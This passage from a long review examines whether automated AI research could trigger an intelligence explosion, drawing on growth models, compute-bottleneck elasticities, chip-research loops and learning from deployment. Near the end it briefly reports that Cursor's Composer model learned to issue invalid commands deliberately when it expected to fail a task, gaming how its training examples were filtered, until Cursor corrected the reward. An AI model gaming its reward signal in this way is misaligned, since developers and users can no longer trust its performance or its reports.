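| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
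| Linear programming (a method of planning and optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has a particularly weak basis. It relies on a remark that algorithms had improved at least as much as hardware, which Erdil and colleagues took to mean a doubling every two years. Testing a chess program uses computing power, so the chess estimate of 0.83 is partly the return to running more experiments, which a company with fixed chips would struggle to do.

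For the American economy as a whole, the same methods give returns of about 0.25, and the data are consistent with the number of researchers having had no effect. Software is a much better candidate for self-sustaining acceleration than technology in general.

Eth and Davidson drew heavily on this work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that they divided the rate of progress in each field by the growth of its inputs and estimated returns of 1 to 4. Almost all of that range favours acceleration, which explains their conclusion. But the range relies on this shortcut, which overstated the returns for chess almost threefold.

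Tadepalli's own estimate separates two kinds of progress that the basic test combines. Better AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and it can get more work out of each chip on the tasks it already does. Both have to improve quickly enough for AI research to accelerate itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only the share of tasks grows, the company has to spread the same amount of AI work over more tasks.

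The returns are estimated at 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency has been improving. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

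Other estimates of that speed differ just as much. Cunningham and colleagues list figures from roughly threefold to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a language model. If research effort has tripled each year, as they assume, the returns are between 1 and 2.1.

### How fast and how far

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, or 900 times as much research labour. The stock of chips never grows, and nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. The result depends mainly on three uncertain numbers:

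- how much faster software progress becomes at the start (2 to 32 times, with a median of 8)
- the returns to research after that (0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2)
- how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits (a factor of 10^6 to 10^16)

The simulation adjusts the returns to AI research downwards for scarce computing power and upwards because AI researchers would also become smarter. The returns fall to zero as software approaches its limits.

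Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years will. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress within four months at about 40% and 10%. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

The paper counts years of overall progress, attributing half of that progress to software and half to more chips. Three years of overall progress therefore means six years of software progress. At the median starting speed, software would advance by eight years in the first year even without further acceleration, equivalent to four years of overall progress. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial jump in speed. Ten years of overall progress in one year would also require favourable returns to research and distant limits on software progress.

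The evidence for the jump is thin. In Davidson and Houlden's source, five AI researchers estimated how much so many automated researchers would speed up AI progress, and their answers averaged a factor of 5. When they estimated each cause of the speed-up separately, the average was a factor of 14. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers, especially the distance to the limits.

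### When experiments run short

AI researchers usually have to test an idea by training a model with it, which takes computing power. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold while the chips stay the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before.

A standard formula from economics shows how much this could matter. With experimental compute *K*, research labour *L* and equal weights on both,

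research input = (½*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Let both inputs start at 1, and set σ to 0.7. The inner exponent is then about −0.43, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the compute term is left, and research input is ½^(−2.33), or about 5. This is the weak-links formula again, with a shortage of experiments in place of tasks that only people can do.

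| Research labour | Research input at σ = 0.7 | Research input at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| 900 times | 4.5 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | Unlimited |

A fivefold increase in research input would produce a burst of progress. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year, the returns to research are 1.2, and research input jumps fivefold and stays there. Efficiency then rises about eightfold in the first year, doubles in the second and grows by only 56% in the third, because ideas get harder to find and research input is no longer growing. Progress returns to its old speed once efficiency has risen about sevenfold. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view, as Forethought describes it, that the acceleration is unlikely to outlast a tenfold gain in efficiency.

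Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that returns above 1 are not enough for an explosion when σ is below 1. Each discovery would have to make the next one easier to find, and in that case a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion too. When σ is exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the returns multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If labour and compute have equal weights, the returns themselves must exceed 2.

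In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give experimental compute a weight of about two thirds. This reduces the estimated returns to a third of their unadjusted value, which puts them below 1. Tadepalli, whose model leaves out experimental compute, lists Ho and Whitfill's unadjusted estimate for language models as 1.89, so the adjusted estimate would be about 0.6.

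### Is an AI company like a factory?

Erdil and Barnett take their elasticity of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing. Research resembles manufacturing in one respect, since a company can't keep improving its products by adding engineers if it has nothing to test them on. But researchers can get more out of the same hardware by thinking harder, because they can find a smaller test, stop a failing run early or catch a bug before it wastes a week of computing. Factory workers usually can't make a machine stamp more parts that way, which suggests that the elasticity is higher in research. Manufacturing data also come from ordinary changes in the mix of workers and machines, so they are a poor guide to what happens when one input grows 900-fold.

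The fivefold limit depends just as much on the equal weights. AI researchers surveyed for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. With equal weights and a σ of 0.7, the formula gives a 76% slowdown. Matching the researchers' answer without changing σ requires lowering the weight on compute to about 0.15, which raises the limit from 5 times to about 90 times.

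Spending data suggest a lower limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If the weights match these cost shares, compute's weight is two thirds and the limit falls to 2.6 times. So even if 0.7 is right, the limit could be anywhere from about 3 to 90. Neither source is enough to determine the weights, because the researchers were guessing about a world with fewer chips, and costs only show how companies value small changes.

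Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in that time. The two inputs would seem to be good substitutes if companies bought so much more compute that its share of spending rose. This approach gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that scarce compute would not prevent an explosion.

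But the models also grew, so if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest model, each experiment became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. Allowing for this changes the estimate to −0.10. Under the theory, the true value cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

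The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

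### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

One reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model to a given level of ability takes half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many such experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help if experiments must be close to full size. A company will use the more efficient algorithm to train a better model on all its chips, so a full-size experiment will still take as many chips as before.

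Better predictions from small experiments would help more. If a company can learn what it needs from a run one thousandth of full size, it can do a thousand times as many runs on the same hardware. But a fixed improvement raises the limit only once. For research to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

Automated researchers might also choose better experiments. AI 2027's forecasters considered smaller tests, better priorities and less wasted computing. They estimated that AI as good as the best human programmers would make progress 5 times as fast, and that AI superhuman at research as a whole would do so 417 times as fast. The difference suggests that good judgement could do far more than extra researchers to overcome the shortage of computing power. Current AI systems are weaker at judgement, so this benefit may come late.

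### Gains that appear only at large scale

The estimates of returns assume that an algorithm is equally helpful whatever the size of the training run. Anson Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that any differences between small and large runs were negligible. They estimated that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by experiment. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Even counting improvements they knew only from other studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

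Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more in larger training runs. The first is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. The second is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. When they extended these trends to the large runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, and the two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

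That is a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had only 29 million adjustable parameters. They also didn't test better training data, and they covered only methods developed by 2023. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because the experiments themselves show the transformer's advantage growing.

If the gains from better algorithms depend on training compute, some of the progress credited to research really came from bigger computers, and historical data overstate the returns to research for a company with fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's ability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Such effects would also make small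 experiments less useful, because an algorithm that excels only in large runs can look mediocre in a small one.

In reply, Cunningham and colleagues argue that companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to keep buying chips. With a fixed stock, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Their existing data centres are also large enough to benefit from many methods that fail at small scale. This reply is plausible, but companies would be searching in a new direction, where nobody has measured the returns.

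### How many researchers can work at once

Duplicated research could also limit even a company with plenty of chips, because two teams that make the same discovery add only one idea. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026), Trammell argues that standard growth models underestimate this problem.

Those models allow for duplicated work through the exponent λ. With λ at about 0.4, the value for chess, 900 times as many researchers make progress about 14 times as fast. But the same formula implies that a large enough team could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell considers this impossible because engineers have to try one improvement before they can design the next.

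In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work and combine the results. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual test still applies. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

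A new copy of an AI researcher starts with everything the other copies know, and all of them can share code and experiment records immediately. But copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT faster, and observing when extra agents stop helping. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has run a related experiment that varied spending. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and smarter agents might not get stuck so soon.

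### If the loop fails

The returns to AI software research seem to be around 1 or somewhat higher before accounting for the scarcity of experiments, which could easily push them below 1. A burst of rapid progress therefore looks more likely than sustained acceleration on fixed hardware.

A burst could still matter a great deal. In the example with a fivefold limit, a company makes nearly two years' worth of software progress in the first year, which might give it a decisive lead in cyber operations. Automated medical research doesn't depend on this loop, because an AI system can help find a cure without improving the next AI system. Automated AI research could still come first and bring forward the automation of other jobs, though perhaps by a year or two rather than decades.

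An AI company could not keep accelerating its research in a self-sufficient data centre. It would need more chips, and therefore more factories, electricity and revenue to pay for them. Erdil and Barnett count nearly all of that as ordinary work.

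## Combining research and production in one growth model

An AI company that runs short of chips has to buy them from the rest of the economy, so a model of software research alone can't show whether AI progress will keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues' 2026 growth model covers four activities: software research, chip research, research on everything else, and ordinary production. AI automates some share of the tasks in each, and part of the economy's output pays for more chips.

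### One trip round the loop

In the model, the size of the AI workforce depends on the product of three quantities: the efficiency of AI software, the computing power per dollar spent on chips, and the amount spent on chips. Software research raises software efficiency, and chip research raises computing power per dollar. General research and ordinary production raise chip spending, because a richer economy can afford more chips.

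Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a wider audience, imagine AI that can do 20% of the tasks workers used to do in every sector. Suppose the number of AI workers then rises by 10%. Since AI does a fifth of the work, the labour available in each sector rises by about 2%. In the long run this has four effects:

- 2% more software research makes AI software about 2% more efficient.
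- 2% more chip research makes chips about 10% better.
- 2% more general research raises output by about 1.1%.
- 2% more labour in production raises output by 2%.

The extra output pays for about 3% more chips. Together with the gains in software and chip quality, this means the original 10% increase in AI workers leads to a further increase of about 15%. Each round adds more than the last, so growth keeps speeding up. If AI could do only 13% of tasks, the same 10% increase would lead to a further 9.8%, and the increases would slowly shrink.

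Dividing each effect on the AI workforce by the original increase gives the general condition. Growth is explosive if

*f*<sub>S</sub> + 5*f*<sub>C</sub> + 0.53*f*<sub>R</sub> + *f*<sub>P</sub> > 1

where the four *f*s are the shares of tasks that AI has automated in software research, chip research, general research and production.

### Where the weights come from

Software research has a weight of 1 because the model assumes that doubling it eventually doubles the efficiency of AI software (returns of exactly 1).

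Chip research has a weight of 5 because its returns have historically been much higher. By Jones's figures, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times from 1971 to 2010, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. Dividing the first number by the second gives a return of almost 5.

In the study by Bloom and his co-authors, doubling research across the whole economy eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32 of a doubling. Dividing 0.32 by labour's share of income, about 0.6, accounts for the extra capital that better methods lead to, and gives a weight of 0.53 on general research.

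Production has a weight of 1 because, if AI does all the work, doubling both the AI workers and the machines doubles output, which pays for twice as many chips.

Automating a task in chip research therefore does five times as much to make growth explosive as automating one in production. The authors' summary gives a ratio of about ten, which is closer to the ratio between chip research and general research (5 / 0.53 = 9.4).

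### From the threshold to a singularity

The table applies the condition to several combinations. The last column gives the time until output in the model becomes infinite, which economists call a singularity.

| What AI automates | Sum | Result | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | Exactly at the threshold | – |
| All production, nothing else | 1.00 | Exactly at the threshold | – |
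| 13% of tasks everywhere | 0.98 | Almost at the threshold | – |
| 15% of tasks everywhere | 1.13 | Explosive | About 16 years |
| 20% of tasks everywhere | 1.51 | Explosive | About 9 years |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | Explosive | About 6 years |

The dates for 15% and 20% come from the paper's figure. The text of the May 2026 version has them the wrong way round.

A higher sum doesn't always mean an earlier singularity. The last case has a lower sum than 20% automation everywhere but reaches a singularity three years sooner, probably because AI software already improves much faster than most technologies, so automating all of the research on it has a large effect straight away. The condition shows only whether growth eventually explodes. According to the paper, an explosion could take many decades when the sum is close to the threshold.

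Growth also rises well before the threshold. If each pass through the loop returns half of its input, the total effect is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the initial boost. By this rough estimate, growth doubles when the sum reaches 0.5, at about 7% automation everywhere. Davidson and colleagues put the figure at 8%. When the sum reaches 0.9, the total effect is ten times the initial boost, so the last few percentage points of automation before the threshold raise growth far more than the first few.

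### How each loop helps the other

Much of the dispute about automated AI research is over whether the returns to software research exceed 1 when hardware is fixed. In the combined model, growth can be explosive even if they don't. If AI automates all software research and 5% of everything else, the returns only need to exceed about 0.67. The estimate for language models that accounts for scarce experiments was about 0.6, which gives a sum of 0.93, just below the threshold of 1. Automating 7% of everything else instead of 5% would raise the sum to 1.06.

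The economic feedback loop benefits in the same way. Suppose AI automates 80% of production and 10% of each kind of research. Production contributes 0.8 and the three kinds of research together contribute 0.65, so growth is explosive, though neither would be enough alone. This economy could fit Erdil and Barnett's forecast, since most of its AI systems would be doing ordinary work. But its growth would keep accelerating only because AI was also doing some of the research.

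One way to estimate how much each kind of automation contributes is to remove them one at a time. In the six-year case, the sum falls to 0.33 without automated software research but only to 1.28 without automated production. This supports the research-centred view only if the case is realistic, and the case assumes that AI has automated twenty times as large a share of software research as of ordinary work. If AI automates ordinary work first, removing automated production could reduce the sum more.

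The condition also does not affect Barnett's definition of the thesis, which concerns the level of output, not whether growth keeps accelerating. Automating all of production could raise output enormously even if the sum stayed at 1.

Chip research has more influence than the feedback loop that either side emphasizes. Automating a fifth of chip research would reach the threshold without any other automation. In the six-year case, AI does only 5% of chip research, but this accounts for 0.25 of the 0.33 by which the sum exceeds 1.

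### Designing better chips

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, objects that Erdil and Barnett argue against an explosion driven by software but never discuss one driven by software and chip design together. Its author thinks automated AI research is more likely than not to be the main source of explosive growth, with broader automation following from it.

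In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett write that once experiments run short, somebody has to do the physical work of getting more chips. AI could speed this up, but only if companies deployed it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply it too. This describes chip production well, but it doesn't cover AI that designs much better chips for factories that people still build and run. That gap is serious if the weight on chip research is anywhere near 5.

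The weight may be too high, though. Forethought starts from the same figure of 5 and then adjusts it in several steps:

1. The 5 is the return to all the inputs of chip research, including equipment. If human thinking makes up 60% of them, automating only the thinking gives a return of 3.
2. Better chips allow a company to train more capable AI as well as to run more copies of it, which might double the return to 6.
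3. Returns fall as researchers use up the easier improvements, which might bring it down to 4.
4. Experts say that today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, so the true figure is probably lower still, but Forethought expects it to remain comfortably above 1.

The first step is the easiest to defend, because AI can't produce a new lithography machine by reasoning alone. With a weight of 3, the threshold for uniform automation rises from 13% to 18%. The second step is more speculative, and the result depends heavily on its size. Without it, the third step would leave a return of 2, and a weight of 2 would put the uniform threshold at 22%. Chip research would still count for twice as much as production, but its lead would be much smaller than in the model.

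People could also disagree about which view chip research supports. It is explicit research, so it is usually counted in favour of the research-centred view. But a better design doesn't improve the chips a company already owns. Someone has to manufacture and buy new ones, so the gains reach the AI workforce only through ordinary production.

### Making more chips

A third loop, chip production, increases the number of chips rather than their quality. It requires robots and other machines that can build chip factories without human labour. If the robots also improve robot technology, Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about increasing returns applies to this one industry. Scarce raw materials could counteract those returns, but according to Forethought, innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages.

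Human population growth is the main historical example of such a loop. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people grew more food and found better ways to grow it. This shows that acceleration on this scale is possible, but a food surplus turned into more workers almost automatically, whereas robots that can build a chip factory do not yet exist.

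Forethought gives rough odds that AI progress would accelerate once AI had fully taken over the relevant work:

| Loops in operation | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software alone | About 50% |
| Chip design alone | About 65% |
| Chip production alone | About 80% |
| Software and chip design | About 75% |
| All three | About 90% |

The returns of different loops add together, as in the model, so combinations are more likely to accelerate than single loops. If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be 96.5%. Forethought's estimate is lower, at 90%, because the same discovery could weaken several loops at once. For example, both chip loops would be weaker if extra computing power did not make AI much more intelligent, and all three would be weaker if extra intelligence did not help much with research.

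These odds are judgements from a note presented as rough, and they leave out regulation and any deliberate slowdown. They also don't independently support the growth model, because the note draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the model's authors.

Forethought considers the loop closest to the deployment-centred view the most likely to work. It is also the hardest to start, because it needs robots as well as capable software. Even if acceleration is very likely eventually, it could take a long time to arrive.

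### Chess engines and fixed budgets

The model's return of 1 for software comes from chess engines, although the more careful estimate for Stockfish was 0.83. Using 0.83 would lower the sum in the six-year case from 1.33 to 1.16, while using 2, which is within the range for some other software, would raise it to 2.33. The model's result therefore depends less on the chess data than a pure software loop's would, but the date of a singularity could still change a lot.

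The summary also cites work by Ho and colleagues on language models, which is closer to the systems in question. But that work measures only how quickly efficiency rose, not how quickly research effort grew.

Another simplification is that the economy always divides its resources in the same way. A fixed share of output goes to chips, for instance, so spending on chips can grow only as fast as output. But the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures cited by Davidson and colleagues, both because companies have put a rapidly growing share of their money into it and because chips have improved.

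Fixed shares probably make the model's growth too slow at first. If chip research has five times the effect of ordinary production, companies and governments would have a reason to move AI workers into it, though no single firm would collect all of the benefit. In the longer run, fixed shares could make growth too fast, because spending on chips can't exceed total output and investors who lost money would cut their share. GATE, which lets a planner choose how much to invest, handles this part of the problem better.

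### When some tasks still need people

The basic model's most important simplification is its assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. This rules out weak links, so a shortage of human work never limits what AI can add. That is why 13% automation can be enough. Davidson and colleagues themselves consider such bottlenecks an important part of the economics of AI.

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, extra AI workers become less and less useful if they can do only the same tasks as before. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". The explosion condition then depends on the elasticity of output with respect to AI workers instead of the share of tasks that AI has automated, and this elasticity of output falls as AI workers become abundant.

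Their extension of the model allows AI to take over new tasks as the AI workforce grows. Each new task gives the extra AI workers useful work and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI takes over tasks fast enough, this offsets the dampening and growth can still be explosive.

How fast is fast enough? Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and AI starts with 20% of tasks and is as productive at them as people are at theirs. Displaced workers move into the remaining tasks and do them equally well. To keep the elasticity with respect to AI workers at 0.2 after the AI workforce has grown *m*-fold, the share of tasks left to people has to fall to

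1 / (1 + 0.25√*m*)

| Growth of the AI workforce | Elasticity if AI still does 20% of tasks | Share AI must do to keep the elasticity at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 20% |
| 10 times | 0.024 | 44% |
| 100 times | 0.0025 | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 0.00025 | 89% |

Without new automation, a tenfold larger AI workforce would lower the sum in the explosion condition from 1.51 to about 0.18. So the low threshold of 13% can't be relied on in an economy where weak links strongly limit output. AI might pass that threshold and raise growth only temporarily.

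The required pace of automation is fast. The stock of computing power has been more than tripling each year and software efficiency has been roughly tripling, so together they would make the AI workforce grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would have to go from doing 20% of all tasks to doing 89% in three years. Progress on the Remote Labor Index has recently been about that fast, but nothing comparable has happened in nursing, construction or laboratory work. If the AI workforce grew more slowly, the required pace would be easier to meet, but the explosion would take longer.

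Tasks that always need people would eventually stop the process. If they make up 3% of the total, the offset in this example runs out when the AI workforce is about 17,000 times its original size. By then, AI and people together would be doing about 700 times as much useful work as at the start. Weak links would have prevented a singularity, but the change would still be one of the largest in history.

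American growth has long been steady despite automation, which is a reason to take the dampening seriously. The extension fits that record if automation was never fast enough to cause an explosion, but an explosion would then require a clear break with the past.

### The time each loop takes

The growth model treats feedback as continuous, as if each improvement in AI immediately began to produce the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that this makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is. In reality, a company has to train a model, or a factory has to make a chip, before the improvement can contribute to further research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

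An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why this matters. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the process settles at four doublings a year. Computers would then become 16 times as fast every year, which is extraordinary growth but not a singularity.

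Ord proves that this holds generally. Capability can become infinite in finite time only if infinitely many cycles fit into that time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a minimum, ever larger gains per cycle can keep growth accelerating, but capability never becomes infinite in finite time.

Ord does not expect capability to become infinite, and he knows of no one in the field who does. The practical question is how long the model remains a good description before some limit takes over, and the differences between the loops affect the answer. Ord's examples of generation times range from seconds for improving the software tools around an AI model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip lithography. Chip research has the largest weight in the explosion condition, but some of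 its most valuable steps are the slowest.

Other chip research, such as designing better chips for existing factories, is quicker. But if none of the gains from automated chip research arrived within six years, the sum in the six-year case would be only 1.08 over that period. That is close enough to the threshold for an explosion to take decades, according to the paper itself.

More researchers may not shorten these cycles much. Trammell points out that some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra computing power allows more experiments at once without making any one of them finish sooner. Faster chips would speed up training runs but would help less in a chip factory, where engineers have to build and test equipment to learn whether a new process works.

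The model may be too conservative in one respect. Ord notes that this kind of model measures improvements in efficiency, which provide more AI workers of a given ability. But companies can also make each AI worker more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more. Smarter AI researchers might shorten the slow steps, for example by simulating a manufacturing process accurately enough to skip some physical tests.

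## Estimating how much AI improves by being used in real work

In Davidson and colleagues' growth model, ordinary work helps AI progress by paying for chips. It may also help more directly, because an AI system that keeps a firm's books produces records of what works and what goes wrong. If AI can't improve without such experience, AI companies will have to deploy it widely before it can do most jobs, as the deployment-centred view expects. If they can generate the experience artificially, or get enough of it by using AI themselves, selling AI to others will help progress mainly by bringing in revenue.

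Use can improve AI in four ways:

- Records of use become training data for later models.
- Users' corrections and other reactions become a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise.
- Failures show developers what to fix.
- Revenue pays for computing power, which is the economic feedback loop again.

Not all the ways AI improves through use require many users. A developer can fix a bug after seeing it a few times, but user reactions are so noisy that training on them takes an enormous number of them.

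### Following one correction

Suppose a programmer at Tencent Cloud, the cloud-computing business of a Chinese internet company, is writing a billing function. A code-completion model suggests a line that adds 20% tax. The programmer deletes it and writes a line that looks up the rate in the company's own tax table. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe how such a correction changes the model:

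1. The system notes the code on either side of the cursor when the model makes its suggestion.
2. It follows what happens in the gap between these two blocks as the programmer types.
3. When the programmer edits either block or goes to another file, it treats whatever now fills the gap as the correct answer.
4. Another language model cuts the answer down to the part the programmer needed at the time, and a further check removes faulty examples.
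5. Training adjusts the completion model so that it becomes more likely to suggest the lookup line itself.

The programmer doesn't have to rate anything. Users accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%, and performance kept improving as the data grew. From the correction, the model can also learn that the company keeps a tax table, which it couldn't have worked out by reasoning. But the third step assumes that the programmer is right, so mistakes left in the code can become training data too.

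Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, uses reactions as a reward signal instead. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version. The model gains 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is

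0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth making only when the chance is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Seeing fewer bad suggestions helped them, but the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. Acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how much more work AI can do.

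### Gains from live use

Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out longer programming jobs, on data from live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version about every five hours. In a test that gave different versions to different users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

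Results from consumer products are similarly modest. *SERM* (2026) describes a search model that learns from a stream of queries, which cut negative feedback by 1.2% and raised the share of users who returned within 14 days by 0.04%. *AIGQ* (2026) found that daily updates from live clicks consistently raised the click-through rate in a ten-day test on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Orders rose by about 10%, but that figure covers the whole new design, not just the daily updates.

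These gains are small compared with the yearly tripling that researchers estimate for AI software efficiency. But all of these products already worked well, and companies had plenty of data on programming, searching and shopping. The first thousand hours of recorded work in an occupation with hardly any data might produce much larger gains.

Cursor also used Composer's failures to improve how it trained the model. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to notice, because in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score.

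### Data as a by-product of production

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, work out what would happen if a whole economy learned from its own output. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The productivity of machines at a task is

*f* × *D*^η

where *D* is the amount of data on the task and *f* is how easily machines learn from it. The exponent η is between 0 and 1, so doubling the data less than doubles productivity. Every unit of output adds to *D*, whoever produced it. More data make machines better at tasks they already do and let them take over new ones.

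Suppose first that the stock of machines is fixed. Machines eventually take over all tasks if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at most 1/η. Because 1/η is always above 1, this condition holds in any economy with weak links, where the elasticity is below 1. Such an economy can't do without the tasks on which it has little data, so it keeps doing them, which generates the missing data. If the elasticity is above 1/η, machines may concentrate on tasks with plenty of data and leave the rest to people permanently.

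Even full automation arrives slowly in this version. In the paper's simulations with weak links, automation rises roughly with the logarithm of time, so about as much automation happens between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10. Data from one task can also help with another. If chains of these spillovers connect all tasks, machines eventually do every task, whatever the elasticity. But a cluster of data-rich work such as software can attract most of the machines for a long time before the wider economy gets many.

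Growth becomes explosive when the economy can also invest in more machines. With Jones and Tonetti's values for the United States, each dollar of capital produces $0.40 of output a year and capital grows by 3%. If machines do all the work and η is 0.2, doubling the data raises output per dollar to $0.46 and capital growth to 4.2%. After ten doublings, output per dollar is $1.60 and capital grows by 27% a year.

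But explosive growth may not come soon. If data grow no faster than output, those ten doublings would take more than sixty years. The first few could come much faster, because firms have only recently begun recording most kinds of work for AI training.

The result relies on the generous assumptions that data never go out of date, all producers share them for free, and machines keep getting more productive as data accumulate. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that going from a model's error rate to its economic productivity is a substantial assumption.

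The model also supports the deployment-centred view less than it seems to, because human work produces data too. A company could learn from recordings of people without first selling them an AI system. Farboodi and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI expects AI to train on recordings of professionals in all fields doing their daily work. AI companies also hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples of tasks that AI can't yet do. Farboodi and colleagues think this may be only a "cold start" problem, with ordinary production supplying the data later.

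### Adding data to the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues include a data loop of this kind in their model of AI research. Progress keeps accelerating if

*r* + *o*(*t* + *d*) + *e* > 1

where *r* is the strength of the loop through AI research, *o* the effect of capability on output, *t* the effect of training compute on capability, and *d* the effect of data on capability. The last term, *e*, is the loop in which output pays for computing power used in research.

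With invented values of 0.6 for *r*, 0.3 for *o*, 0.5 for *t*, 0.4 for *d* and 0.1 for *e*, the sum is 0.97 and progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration. If *d* rises to 0.6, the sum rises to 1.03 and it does. The data loop contributes only 0.18 of that total, so it can determine whether acceleration sustains itself even when it is far too weak to sustain it alone.

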